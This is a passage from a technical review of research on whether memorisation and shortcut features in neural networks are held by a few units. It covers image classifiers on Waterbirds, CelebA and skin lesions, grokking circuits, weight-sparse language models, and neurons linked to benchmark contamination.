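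Researchers also disagree about where image generators store memories. Some text prompts make these models reproduce a training image almost exactly. *Finding NeMo* (2024) traced 28 such prompts to a single neuron each. In *Finding DoRI*, Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2025) then tested whether removing the neurons this method identifies also removes the images. The share of memorised images that the model could produce from their prompts fell from 98% to 20%. But when the researchers slightly adjusted the list of numbers that represents each prompt inside the model, the share rose to 99%. The same adjustments did not make the model copy images it had not memorised.

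The removed neurons were thus part of one route from the prompt to the image, and the model could still produce the image by other routes. Kowalczuk and colleagues also found that different methods identified different weights for the same image. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) likewise describes memorisation as hard to pinpoint and probably highly distributed.

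*Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads* (2026) argues that memorisation is localised in a few attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between positions. The selected heads contain 61% of the neurons that the NeMo method finds. Both methods start from the known prompts, though, so they could agree on how those prompts lead to memorised output without having found everything the model stores.

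### Memorised exceptions in Waterbirds

The exceptions in Waterbirds have correct labels, but a network that relies on the background may have to memorise them as if they were mislabelled. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) shows how this can happen in a simple model. Each input has a core feature, a shortcut that is easier to learn, and random noise unique to that example. Without the noise, the model first learned the shortcut and then switched to the core feature to fit the exceptions. With the noise, it used each exception's noise to fit that example instead of learning the core feature. The paper also proves that, under certain conditions, a linear model of this kind fits all its training data and then predicts new cases from the shortcut.

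If real networks work like this, the part that handles exceptions might be separate from the part that detects the background. In *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025), You, Dai and colleagues looked for such a part in a standard 50-layer image network trained on Waterbirds. For each of the four groups, they found the channels whose weights had the largest gradients, meaning that changing those weights slightly would affect the group's training error most. They then zeroed the top one, two or three. They also tried choosing the channels with the largest weights, regardless of group.

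Removing a few channels chosen by gradient changed training accuracy by up to 11.96 percentage points in the minority groups and up to 2.15 in the majority groups. The largest minority change corresponds to 22 of the 184 landbirds on water. The largest majority change corresponds to about 23 images if it was among the waterbirds on water, or 75 if it was among the landbirds on land. The removal therefore had a larger percentage effect on the minority groups but affected at least as many majority images.

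Test accuracy changed less. The table shows the size of the change in points, but not its direction, after You and colleagues removed the channels with the largest weights.

| Channels removed | Landbirds on water, training | Landbirds on water, test | Waterbirds on land, training | Waterbirds on land, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.90 | 0.89 | 3.57 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 3.07 | 2.48 | 7.15 | 0.31 |
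| 3 | 1.63 | 2.17 | 10.72 | 0.31 |

The pattern is clear for waterbirds on land but much weaker for landbirds on water, where removing three channels changed test accuracy more than training accuracy. The effect also doesn't grow steadily with the number of channels removed. For landbirds on water, the change in training accuracy shrank from 4.90 to 1.63 points over the first three removals, then rose to 20.72 with five. The training set has only 56 images of waterbirds on land, so each image accounts for about 1.8 points of that group's training accuracy.

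The network had not memorised most of the exceptions, whereas the one trained by Sagawa and colleagues fitted every training image. Before any removal, it correctly classified 47.8% of the landbirds on water and 69.6% of the waterbirds on land in training, against 35.7% and 57.0% in testing. The gap between training and test accuracy, a rough measure of memorisation, is 12 or 13 points in each group, or about 22 landbirds and seven waterbirds. The largest change from removing up to three channels is about as big as this gap, as we would expect if those channels held most of the memorised cases. The change of 20.72 points after removing five channels is well above the gap, so memorised cases alone probably do not explain it.

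### Shortcut or memorised exceptions

You et al. describe their findings both as spurious features in a small set of neurons and as memorisation of minority examples. These two claims lead to different predictions about the effect of removing those neurons.

| What the units hold | Majority groups | Minority groups, training | Minority groups, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The background shortcut | Little change or a fall | A rise | A rise |
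| The shape of the bird | Little change or a fall | A fall | A fall |
| Memorised exceptions | Little change | A fall | Little change |

The earlier table gives only the size of each change, not its direction, but You and colleagues report signed figures for a similar experiment in which they replaced the channels' weights with small random values. Minority training accuracy fell in every case. If the channels detected the background, disabling them should have raised that accuracy, because the background misleads the network on the minority groups. Together with the mostly stable test accuracy, the fall fits memorised exceptions better than the other two possibilities, and it is not evidence that a few channels hold the background shortcut.

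In a second experiment, You et al. retrained the network so that its internal features matched those of a copy without the selected channels. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 64.0% to 80.9%. This result is harder to interpret because the procedure also gives more weight to difficult examples, which could help the minority groups whatever the channels encode. Accuracy still rose by ten points when the copy lacked 10% of the channels instead of 0.01%, so the benefit did not depend on picking out a tiny set.

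### Low confidence as another explanation

Minority examples may also be easier to disturb simply because the network is less sure of them. Here the margin is the gap between the highest score and the next one, and removing a channel changes the answer only if it closes that gap. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) proves a general form of this for altered images: the answer cannot change if

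margin > √2 × D,

where D is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in the scores. The proof uses only the scores before and after, so it holds for removed channels too.

Suppose removing a channel changes every margin by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.5. An example with a margin of 0.3 then has a 27% chance of switching to another answer, while an example with a margin of 3 has almost none. If minority examples usually have small margins, a larger share of them will switch, even if the channel has no special connection with them.

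Pruning experiments show that this kind of unequal damage is common. Pruning shrinks a network by deleting its least important weights, usually those closest to zero. Tran, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy*, pruned a network that classified faces by ethnicity. Heavy pruning sharply reduced accuracy for a group that made up 7% of the images but not for the largest group, which made up 42%, even though the researchers hadn't chosen the weights for their role in any group.

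Tran and colleagues explain the difference with a bound on how much a group's error can grow. The bound rises with the group's gradient and with a term that includes p × (1 − p), where p is the probability the network gives to one of two answers. This product is 0.25 when the network gives both answers equal probability and about 0.01 when it gives one of them 99%. They also show that smaller groups tend to have larger gradients. Because You and colleagues selected channels by gradient, separately for each group, larger effects could be expected in the minority groups even without dedicated memory units.

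The CelebA results in *The Silent Majority*, by You, Dai and colleagues, fit this explanation. CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs. The task is to tell blond from non-blond hair, and gender is the shortcut because few of the blond people are men. The group sizes and accuracies below come from slides on this research and the changes come from the article, so the two sources may not describe exactly the same network.

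| Group | Training images | Accuracy | Change in training accuracy after removing one channel (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-blond men | 66,874 | 99.9% | 0.26 |
| Non-blond women | 71,629 | 97.8% | 2.64 |
| Blond women | 22,880 | 85.9% | 4.85 |
| Blond men | 1,387 | 37.0% | 10.24 |

The lower a group's accuracy, the more it changed. Even blond women, for whom the shortcut gives the right answer, changed more than the two groups with higher accuracy. A special store of memorised exceptions would explain the result for blond men, but not why the change grew steadily as group accuracy fell.

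The low-confidence explanation may be compatible with the stable test accuracy in Waterbirds, even though the network is presumably just as unsure about new minority images as about those it trained on. Training pushes the network towards the right answer on each minority example and pushes less once the answer is right, so many of these examples may be only barely classified correctly. A disturbance would then turn many right answers into wrong ones and few wrong answers into right ones. Among new images, changes in the two directions could cancel out. Counting the changes in each direction would help to settle this, as would comparing majority and minority examples with equal margins. You et al. report neither, and they do not compare the channels they found with randomly chosen ones, so those channels do not yet qualify as decisive units.

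In *FairDropout*, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2025) give stronger evidence for memorising units. They applied the search method of Maini and colleagues to a network trained on CelebA and found that predictions for blond men changed after fewer removals than predictions for other groups. Small margins could explain that difference. But in about 75% of cases, removing the units found for one blond man in the training set also raised worst-group accuracy in testing, which small margins explain less easily. In those cases, the units had helped with a training example while making the network worse at classifying new people.

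Nanfack and Belilovsky then trained a network with units reserved for each example, as in the earlier work on mislabelled images. Its worst-group test accuracy was about 45% with the reserved units switched on and about 80% with them off. The remaining units had learned to recognise blond hair in men reasonably well, but the memorising units had been overriding them.

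## Experiments on tasks whose correct algorithm is known

Researchers can write down an exact rule for some artificial tasks, such as adding two numbers, but not for telling waterbirds from landbirds in a photograph. When they know the rule, they can check whether a small set of units computes it, and can construct inputs on which the correct rule and an approximation to it give different answers.

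### A sparse and a dense solution in one network

Some networks fit all their training examples early on but do poorly on new ones, then suddenly get nearly all the new ones right after much more training. This delayed generalisation, known as grokking, lets researchers compare the units behind a bad solution and a good one in the same network.

Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, trained a network on sparse parity, a task whose correct algorithm is known. Each input is a list of 40 values, +1 or −1, and the label is the product of three of them, which the network has to identify. (With two values instead of three, this is the XOR problem, apart from the sign.) Knowing any two of the three values doesn't help predict the label, so the data contain no shortcut. The network had 1,000 ReLU neurons in one hidden layer and learned from 1,000 examples. Training included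 weight decay, a penalty that keeps the weights small.

To find the active part of the network, Merrill and colleagues ranked the neurons by the size of their incoming weights and found the smallest set of top-ranked neurons that gave the same predictions as the whole network. This subnetwork was dense while the network was only fitting its training data. It shrank by orders of magnitude just as accuracy on new inputs jumped, and ended with six neurons in three runs and eight in the other two.

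The sparse subnetwork implemented the solution that generalised. After the jump, it could reproduce the full network's predictions on test inputs by itself, while the remaining neurons became worse at doing so. Its neurons did not stand out until shortly before the jump, when their weights began to grow quickly and the other neurons' weights decayed.

The sizes six and eight are a clue to what these neurons compute. A standard construction for the product of three values uses eight neurons, one for each combination, and Merrill and colleagues derived a version with six. They suggest that the trained networks use something similar, but this is a guess based on the matching sizes. Four neurons would have been enough. If X is the sum of the three values, then

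label = 1 + 2 × ReLU(X − 1) − ReLU(X + 1) − ReLU(−X − 1),

where the constant 1 takes up the fourth neuron. None of the five runs found this solution, so the networks were compact without being minimal.

The dense subnetwork may have done more than memorise. The researchers trained a small transformer on addition, and before grokking, its accuracy on new sums matched the share whose swapped version (5 + 3 for 3 + 5, for example) was in the training data. It had apparently learned that order doesn't matter before it learned to add.

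### Why the generalising solution wins

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explain the switch through the cost of each solution. With weight decay, training minimises

prediction error + ½ × α × P²,

where α sets the strength of the penalty and P is the parameter norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. A network that already gets every training example right can still reduce its error by becoming more confident, but this takes larger weights. Weight decay therefore favours the circuit that produces the most confident answers for a given norm, which Varma and colleagues call the more efficient one.

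A memorising circuit has to store something for every new example, while a general rule doesn't need to store more as examples are added, so above some critical amount of data the general rule is more efficient. If it is also slower to learn, the network memorises first and generalises later.

Varma and colleagues tested this on addition modulo 113, where the answer is the remainder when the sum is divided by 113. As the dataset grew, networks trained on random labels, which could only memorise, needed a larger norm to reach the same confidence, while networks that had learned the general rule did not. The theory also predicted that a network could lose the rule after learning it. When the researchers continued training a successful network on a small enough subset of its data, its test accuracy fell to almost zero, regardless of the strength of the weight decay.

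Later papers disagree about how much the weight norm matters. Varma and colleagues had already acknowledged that networks can grok without weight decay. In *When Data Falls Short* (2025), networks trained without weight decay to imitate a network that had already grokked also came to generalise, while their norm kept rising. But *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) reports a lower norm at generalisation than at memorisation in all 14 runs with a delay between the two. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) suggests that the norm governs when a network generalises and the formation of circuits governs what it learns, but the only evidence connecting the two is that they happen at the same time. Leon (2026) reviews the competing explanations in *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* and finds no unified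 account yet.

A late jump in accuracy also doesn't prove that the expected circuit has formed. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) describes "fake grokking", in which transformers showed the jump without the circuit.

### The same algorithm in few neurons or many

Efficiency under weight decay does not explain why the winning solution used so few neurons. If we split one ReLU neuron into ten copies and divide all their incoming and outgoing weights by √10, the output stays the same. The weight norm, and therefore the weight decay penalty, also stays the same, because there are ten times as many weights and each squared weight is a tenth of what it was.

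Sager, Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, found that the details of training determine how many neurons a network uses. They trained networks with 256 neurons in the first hidden layer on addition modulo 31. Networks are known to solve such tasks by treating each number as an angle on a circle and adding the angles. In some runs, the researchers rescaled the gradients so that every neuron in that layer received an equally strong learning signal. Both kinds of network learned the angle method, but they spread it over different numbers of neurons. The researchers measured this with

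effective neurons = (a₁ + … + aₙ)² ÷ (a₁² + … + aₙ²),

where each a is the size of one neuron's outgoing weights. The result is n if all the neurons have equal weights and 1 if only a single neuron has any.

| | Standard training | Equalised signals |
|---|---|---|
| Effective neurons, out of 256 | 154 | 254 |
| Test accuracy | 99.8% | 97.6% |
| Neurons removed, most damaging first, before accuracy fell below 50% | 23 | 61 |
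| Share of neurons that could go, smallest first, with accuracy still above 90% | 62% | 20% |

The small difference in accuracy disappeared in networks with 2,048 neurons, where both kinds scored 99.8%. The solution was still more concentrated after standard training, when 33 to 98 neurons were enough for 95% accuracy, compared with 138 to 229 after equalised training. Sager and colleagues could also spread out the solution to sparse parity. They explain that a neuron stays in use only if its learning signal is strong relative to the pull of weight decay or a similar term. The number of decisive neurons is therefore partly a by-product of the optimiser, even when the algorithm is correct.

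A network can generalise before it becomes sparse. *MINAR* (2026) describes a network that learned Bellman-Ford, a method for finding shortest paths, and generalised almost immediately. The smallest circuit sufficient for the task was large at that point and shrank only with further training, under a penalty on the weights.

### Language models with most weights held at zero

Parity and modular addition are very different from what language models do. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, looked for equally clear algorithms in small language models that they trained at OpenAI on Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each table of weights and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the share they kept during the first half of training, and in the sparsest models only about one weight in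 1,000 was nonzero. This meant each neuron could connect to only a few others.

They then wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of code. To find the circuit for a task, they attached an on-off switch to every node, where a node is a neuron or a single number that a layer reads or writes. An optimiser adjusted the switches to keep the task error low with as few nodes as possible. Each switched-off node stayed at its average over the training data. The target error was 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer.

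The circuits had roughly one sixteenth as many connections as circuits found the same way in ordinary dense models that predicted code equally well. They were sufficient by construction, because they met the target with everything else fixed at its average. Gao and colleagues tested whether they were also necessary by ablating only the circuit, which severely damaged performance.

A small circuit can be sufficient for a prediction without being necessary for it. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), a median of 12 neurons was enough to reproduce at least 95% of the probability that a model gave to the next word of a story. For some words, removing the circuit left much of that probability intact, which suggests that other neurons could support the same prediction.

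### How the model closes a string

Python programmers can put text in single or double quotation marks, but the closing mark must match the opening one. One of the 20 tasks is to choose the right closing mark for text that starts directly after a round bracket. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and nine connections.

It relies on an attention head, which compares a "query" at the current position with a "key" at each earlier position, and copies over the "values" from the positions that match best. The circuit works as follows:

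1. The opening mark enters the model as a pattern of numbers that differs between single and double quotes.
2. Two neurons in the first layer turn this pattern into two signals. One is positive for any opening quote. The other is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.
3. At the end of the text, an attention head uses the first signal as its key, so it finds the opening quote and ignores the words in between. It uses the second signal as its value, so it copies the type of quote to the current position.
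4. A positive value leads the model to close with a double quote, and a negative value with a single one.

This is the intended rule, at least for the kind of text in the task. The components involved have only 41 connections to the rest of the model, including the nine in the circuit, which limits their ability to serve a second, hidden function. Some of the nodes, but not all, have the same meaning throughout the training data.

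### How the model counts brackets

In another task, the model must close a Python list with one square bracket or two. A flat list such as [1, 2] needs one, while a list whose last item is itself a list needs two. The correct rule is to count the brackets still open.

In Gao and colleagues' simplified description, the circuit has seven nodes and four connections. It first detects every opening square bracket. An attention head then averages this signal over all positions so far, because its query is close to zero and all of them match equally well. A second head predicts two closing brackets if this average exceeds a threshold.

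The circuit therefore measures the number of opening brackets divided by the length of the text, not how many are still open. Suppose it closes two brackets when this average is above 0.15 and one when it is below. A flat list with one opening bracket in ten tokens (words, numbers or symbols) gives 0.10, and a nested list with two in ten gives 0.20, so the circuit gets both right. Adding two tokens before the flat list, one of them a stray bracket, raises the average to 2 ÷ 12, or 0.17, and the circuit wrongly closes two brackets. If the nested list grows to 20 tokens with no more brackets, its average falls to 0.10 and the circuit wrongly closes only one.

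The model did make both kinds of mistake. It closed a flat list with two brackets when an earlier code comment contained an unmatched opening bracket. It closed long nested lists with only one, and these errors tracked the fall in the averaged signal. Similarly capable dense models also failed on long lists, so that flaw was not unique to sparse training.

Bracket density is a shortcut that correlates with nesting only in typical examples of the task. Here a handful of units, in a circuit that people can follow from start to finish, compute an approximation that fails under a distribution shift. The researchers could predict the failure from what the units computed, but not from their number.

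### Circuits that pruning can invent

A circuit found by pruning may also work differently from the model itself. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, trained similar models on simple stories and again mostly found smaller circuits in the sparse ones. Drori then pruned a model for a nonsense task that it had no reason to learn, in which "when" had to follow sentences about a woman and "is" had to follow sentences about a man. Pruning still found a circuit with over 95% accuracy, using about 30 nodes, compared with about ten for the sensible task of choosing "she" or "he".

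In another of Drori's tests, two rules fit the prompts equally well. In prompts such as "when Leo went to the shop, Mia urged", the next word should be "him", for Leo. If the two people always differ in gender, choosing the pronoun opposite to the second person's gender also gives the right answer. Drori pruned the model using only such prompts, then tested the resulting circuits on prompts where both people had the same gender. The full model gave the right word an average probability of 81% on these prompts, so it must have used the first name. Many of the pruned circuits gave it a probability near zero because they used the second name. Someone who looked only at those circuits would have concluded that the model relied on a shortcut when it did not.

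Drori fixed the removed nodes at zero and thinks that fixing them at their averages, as Gao and colleagues did, might give more faithful circuits. This criticism applies less to the bracket result because the long lists caused errors in the full model as well as the pruned circuit.

### From known algorithms to natural data

In sparse parity, a network can only learn the rule or memorise. Natural data also contain shortcuts, and a network could become sparser by switching from memorising to a shortcut. Grokking experiments on parity cannot measure how often that happens. Varma and colleagues also expect realistic tasks to involve many circuits that differ in efficiency and speed of learning, rather than one that memorises and one that generalises.

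The weight-sparse models were trained on realistic code, but Gao and colleagues wrote the tasks by hand and chose three for close study because their circuits looked simple. Such models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still lists as unsolved the problem of keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

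Most of what these models compute also remains unexplained. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) had a language model write short descriptions of when each weight matters, then tested the descriptions on new text. The descriptions were reliable for about 15% of the nonzero weights in one of OpenAI's sparse models and 0.4% in an ordinary dense model.

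There is some early evidence that dense models work in similar ways. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model and translators between its activations and a dense model's. When they changed the sparse model's signal for quote type and translated the change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote.

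## Models trained on data with a known shortcut

Researchers may know of a shortcut in a set of skin lesion images even though nobody can write down the exact rule for telling malignant lesions from benign ones. They can then look for the units that respond to the shortcut, remove them and check whether the model stops relying on the shortcut. In most experiments of this kind, the shortcut was not confined to a few units that could be removed. Some classifiers also became more robust by using fewer units.

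### Scoring units by their heatmaps

Le and colleagues used skin-lesion data in which only benign lesions have coloured patches, so they pasted patches into images of malignant lesions for testing. One of their networks was ResNet-18, a convolutional network with 512 units in its last hidden layer.

For each of these units they made heatmaps with GradCAM, a standard method for estimating which parts of an image influence a unit most. They kept only the strongest region of each heatmap and defined the neuron spurious score as

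score = average over images of (area of the region that lies on the patch ÷ area of the region).

A unit's score runs from 0, if its strongest region never touches the patch, to 1, if that region always lies on the patch. Over 50 training images, the units' scores ranged from 0 to 0.8. Le and colleagues then disconnected the units that scored above 0.7. In a separate test, they fine-tuned the last layer on data with equal numbers from each group. The table shows the accuracy on each group.

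| Change to the network | Benign, no patch | Benign, patch | Malignant, no patch | Malignant, patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 99% | 57% | 37% |
| High-scoring units removed | 90% | 100% | 59% | 40% |
| Last layer fine-tuned | 81% | 99% | 75% | 51% |
| Both | 81% | 99% | 77% | 56% |

Even the three-point gain from removing the high-scoring units overstates the effect on the shortcut. A patch lowered accuracy on malignant lesions by 20 points before the removal (from 57% to 37%) and by 19 points after it. The removal mainly made the network slightly more likely to classify any lesion as malignant.

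Fine-tuning the last layer had a similar but larger effect. Worst-group accuracy rose by 14 points, but the difference a patch made to accuracy on malignant lesions grew from 20 points to 24, and accuracy on benign lesions without a patch fell by 11 points. Higher worst-group accuracy alone does not show that a network relies less on the shortcut.

### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko and colleagues' deep feature reweighting replaces a model's last layer and leaves every hidden unit unchanged. It fits the new layer by logistic regression on a small held-out set with equal numbers of images from each group.

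Retraining the last layer can work only if the network has already learned the core feature, which it usually has on Waterbirds. Kirichenko and colleagues trained one network on images in which the background always matched the bird. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test images but 94% when the birds stood on plain grey. The network's scores for a picture were also close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and for the background alone. If the two contributions add up this way, a new last layer may be able to reduce the background's contribution and keep the bird's.

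Le and colleagues applied the method to ResNet-18 and to a vision transformer:

| Network and data | Worst-group accuracy | Last-layer weights set to zero | Average spurious score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, skin lesions | 37% → 71% | 80% | 0.40 → 0.39 |
| ResNet-18, Waterbirds | 46% → 82% | 52% | 0.45 → 0.42 |
| Transformer, skin lesions | 16% → 76% | 89% | 0.23 → 0.26 |
| Transformer, Waterbirds | 66% → 86% | 37% | 0.14 → 0.14 |

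The new skin-lesion classifier used about 100 of ResNet-18's 512 units and did far better on the worst group than the original, which could use all of them, but average accuracy fell from 85% to 79%. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023), an earlier study by the same team, found an even smaller set in the larger ResNet-50, which has 2,048 units in its last hidden layer. On skin lesions, reweighting set 96% of the weights to zero, leaving about 80 units.

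Here the classifier that depended on only 80 of 2,048 units was the one researchers had retrained to avoid a shortcut, although such a small set might suggest one. But the improvement may not have come from dropping units. Kirichenko and colleagues use regularisation, and a penalty on the size of the weights can set many of them to zero, as in the census experiment. When two units carry the same information, such a penalty may keep one and drop the other, regardless of what they respond to.

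The spurious scores also suggest that reweighting does not work by discarding the patch units, since the average score hardly moved. A small example shows how a classifier can ignore a shortcut while using units that detect it. Suppose unit A responds to both the lesion and the patch, and unit B responds only to the patch:

A − B = (lesion + patch) − patch = lesion.

Unit B would have a high spurious score, but removing it would make the network rely on the shortcut again. Le and colleagues likewise think that reweighting changes how the network combines its units but doesn't remove what it has learned about the patch.

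After reweighting in the 2023 study, ResNet-50 classified both malignant and benign lesions more accurately when they had a patch. Its accuracy was 98.6% with a patch and 85.8% without one for malignant lesions, and 95.8% and 77.7% for benign lesions. One possible reason is that software had pasted in every patch on a malignant lesion, including those in the 60 such images available for retraining. The new layer could have learned to tell pasted patches from real ones, which would be another shortcut.

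### Pruning the layers below

*Out of Spuriousity* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2024) introduces PruSC, a method that removes connections throughout the network and needs no group labels. It relies on the observation that images with the same shortcut tend to have similar activations in the last hidden layer. For a network trained only to recognise blond hair in CelebA, Le and colleagues sorted the training images into eight clusters by these activations. The clusters matched gender slightly better (97.3%) than hair colour (97.0%).

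PruSC works in four steps:

1. Sort the training images into clusters by their activations.
2. Choose a balanced subset, usually about 10% of the data, that includes images whose label is unusual for their cluster. These are likely to be exceptions to the shortcut.
3. Freeze the weights and train an on-off switch for each one. The objective favours correct answers and few active weights. It also makes images of the same class more alike if they come from different clusters, and pushes apart images in the same cluster.
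4. Fine-tune the remaining weights on the balanced subset.

After PruSC removed about half of ResNet-50's weights, worst-group accuracy rose from 34.4% to 75.1% on skin lesions, from 49.7% to 89.7% on CelebA and from 74.9% to 82.5% on Waterbirds. Retraining only the last layer on the same kind of balanced subset gave 48.8% on skin lesions, so changes to earlier layers mattered. But PruSC also fine-tunes the weights it keeps, so pruning may not explain all of the improvement.

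On ResNet-18, PruSC raised worst-group accuracy on skin lesions to 73%, about the same as reweighting. It set 65% of the last-layer weights to zero, and the average spurious score fell from 0.40 to 0.18. Reweighting produced a sparser last layer but kept more of the units that respond to patches.

Pruning does not generally make a network robust. Tran and colleagues found on face data that deleting the smallest weights can reduce accuracy most for the smallest groups. PruSC instead chooses which connections to keep using an objective designed to break up the clusters that a shortcut creates.

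### What the spurious score can miss

A heatmap shows which part of the image activates a unit, but not which property of that part matters. Le and colleagues give the example of a unit that seemed to respond to the edge of a patch. Its heatmap hardly overlapped the patch, so the unit got a low score.

The score also depends on how much of the image the shortcut covers. If the background fills 70% of a Waterbirds image, a unit whose heatmap covers the whole image scores 0.7 without distinguishing water from land. A calibration patch covers much less, so the same score means different things in the two datasets.

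An average score of 0.5 could mean that half of a unit's heatmap lies on the patch in every image, or that all of it does in half of the images. Many of ResNet-18's mid-range scores came from the mixed units described earlier. One such unit in the 2023 study focused on the lesion when there was no patch and on the patch when there was one. Removing a unit like this could damage the core feature along with the shortcut.

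In the vision transformer, heatmaps tended to spread over the whole image, so most scores were low even though the network relied heavily on the patch. Low scores across a network are therefore not evidence that it ignores the shortcut.

Another experiment by Le and colleagues gives more direct evidence that ResNet-18 stored the patch and the lesion partly together. To try to remove connections needed only for patches, they froze the network's weights and trained switches to turn them on or off, using all the training images except benign lesions with a patch. After the removal, a patch lowered accuracy on malignant lesions by only four points, from 49% to 45%, compared with 20 points before. But the removal also lowered accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch from 57% to 49%, so the connections that carried the patch had also helped the network recognise malignant lesions.

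### Choosing units from the network's mistakes

Heatmap scores require someone to know what the shortcut is and mark it in the images. Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025), in *NeuronTune*, use the network's mistakes instead. For each class and each unit in the last hidden layer, they compute

δ = median activation on misclassified images − median activation on correctly classified images,

where all the images belong to that class. Consider a unit that detects land. Most of the waterbirds that a network gets wrong are on land, so the unit's median activation might be 1.2 on the mistakes and 0.2 on the correct answers. Its δ for waterbirds is then 1.0. NeuronTune zeroes every unit that has a positive δ for any class, then retrains the last layer on data with equal numbers from each class.

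Zheng and colleagues zeroed selected units in a ResNet-50 and retrained its last layer. Worst-group accuracy rose from 72.6% to 92.2% on Waterbirds and from 47.2% to 83.1% on CelebA, while average accuracy fell by three or four points. Retraining the last layer without zeroing any units raised worst-group accuracy to only 82.7% on Waterbirds and 53.9% on CelebA, so most of the gain on CelebA came from zeroing the selected units.

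The choice of images also mattered. When the researchers looked for mistakes in the training set instead of held-out images, worst-group accuracy was 78.0% on Waterbirds and 58.5% on CelebA. A network that has memorised the exceptions to a shortcut makes few mistakes on them, so the training set gives less information about the shortcut.

In a version that used some held-out images for retraining, setting the selected units to zero gave 87.3% on CelebA. Reducing their activations to between 20% and 80% of their original values gave 71.5% to 73.1%, about the same as leaving them alone. The retrained layer can probably undo a partial reduction, because a weight five times as large makes up for an activation cut to a fifth.

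A positive δ doesn't prove that a unit encodes a shortcut. A unit that detects a core feature, such as a beak typical of landbirds, could also be more active on waterbirds that the network mistakes for landbirds. Zheng and colleagues expect most units to mix core and spurious features, and they do not claim that the suppressed units are purely spurious. Their rule also doesn't limit how many units it removes, so its success is not evidence that only a few units encoded the shortcut.

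### Editing one weight

Hakemi, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization*, change just one last-layer weight for each class they edit. To find it, they copy the network and train a new last layer on the copy to predict the shortcut itself, such as whether the background is water or land. They then rank this layer's connections by how active the unit is when the shortcut is present and how strongly the error depends on the weight. The ranking favours connections that matter specifically for the shortcut. They use the top-ranked connection to choose which weight to edit in the original network.

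The full edit replaces the weight w with

−(S − w² + 1) ÷ w,

where S is the sum of the squares of all the weights that feed into the same class score. This makes the boundary for that class perpendicular to the old one. The researchers usually go only part of the way, and choose how far by trying different amounts.

The best amount was 13% for Waterbirds and 65% for CelebA. Worst-group accuracy rose from 75.3% to 93.2% on Waterbirds and from 48.8% to 84.9% on CelebA.

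It is tempting to conclude that the whole shortcut passed through one connection, but a calculation shows why this does not follow. If w is 0.5 and S is 4, the full edit changes the weight to −9.5. Going 13% of the way changes it to

0.5 + 0.13 × (−9.5 − 0.5) = −0.8.

The unit used to count in favour of the class and now counts against it, more strongly than it counted in favour. So a single unit that detects the background can offset many other units that favour that background, as unit B cancelled the patch in the earlier example. Setting the weight to zero would be a better test of how much the network relied on that unit.

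The method also requires knowing the shortcut. Hakemi and colleagues need some images with known groups because they choose the size of the edit by checking average and worst-group accuracy, though they do not need group labels for the original training data.

The edit works less well when the unwanted feature shares its units with others. The researchers took a network that sorted handwritten digits into odd and even, and tried to remove what it had learned about each digit in turn. They succeeded with every digit except 3, and suspect the edit failed there because nearly everything that identifies a 3 also appears in an 8.

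### Memorised benchmark answers in language models

A language model can score high on a test because the test questions were in its training data, a problem researchers call contamination. In *Establishing Trustworthy LLM Evaluation via Shortcut Neuron Analysis*, Zhu, Tu and colleagues (2025) looked for the neurons responsible in Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. They contaminated copies of each model by fine-tuning them on data that included 657 test questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and trained other copies on different material for comparison.

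They scored the units in two ways. The first score measures how much a unit's activation on the test questions differs between a contaminated and a clean model. The second comes from patching, which here means replacing activations with those of the original model on the same text, at every step as the answer is written:

causal score = accuracy lost by the contaminated model + 1 − accuracy lost by the clean model.

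If patching lowers the contaminated model's performance by 30 points and the clean model's by two, the score is 0.30 + 1 − 0.02 = 1.28. A high score means the units matter for the inflated result and little else.

Patching the 5,000 highest-ranked units, or 1.4% of those in Llama 2 7B, had these effects on accuracy on the test questions:

| Added training data | Before patching | After patching |
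|---|---|---|
| None | 18.5% | 18.5% |
| Test questions, once | 40.5% | 27.0% |
| Test questions, five times | 80.0% | 30.2% |
| Reworded test questions, five times | 46.5% | 26.8% |
| GSM8K's official training questions | 35.0% | 28.5% |
| A different mathematics set | 19.5% | 19.0% |

Patching removed 81% of the gain (49.8 of 61.5 points) in the model that had seen the questions five times, and 61% of the gain in the model that had seen them once.

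Zhu and colleagues call these units shortcut neurons, but the inflated scores come largely from memorisation, because the answers were in the models' training data. The units probably don't store particular answers, because patching the same 5,000 also lowered the accuracy of a model contaminated with a different mathematics benchmark, from 83.2% to 38.5%. The original model scored 29.1%. The units may instead be part of a general mechanism that fine-tuned models use to reproduce answers from their training data.

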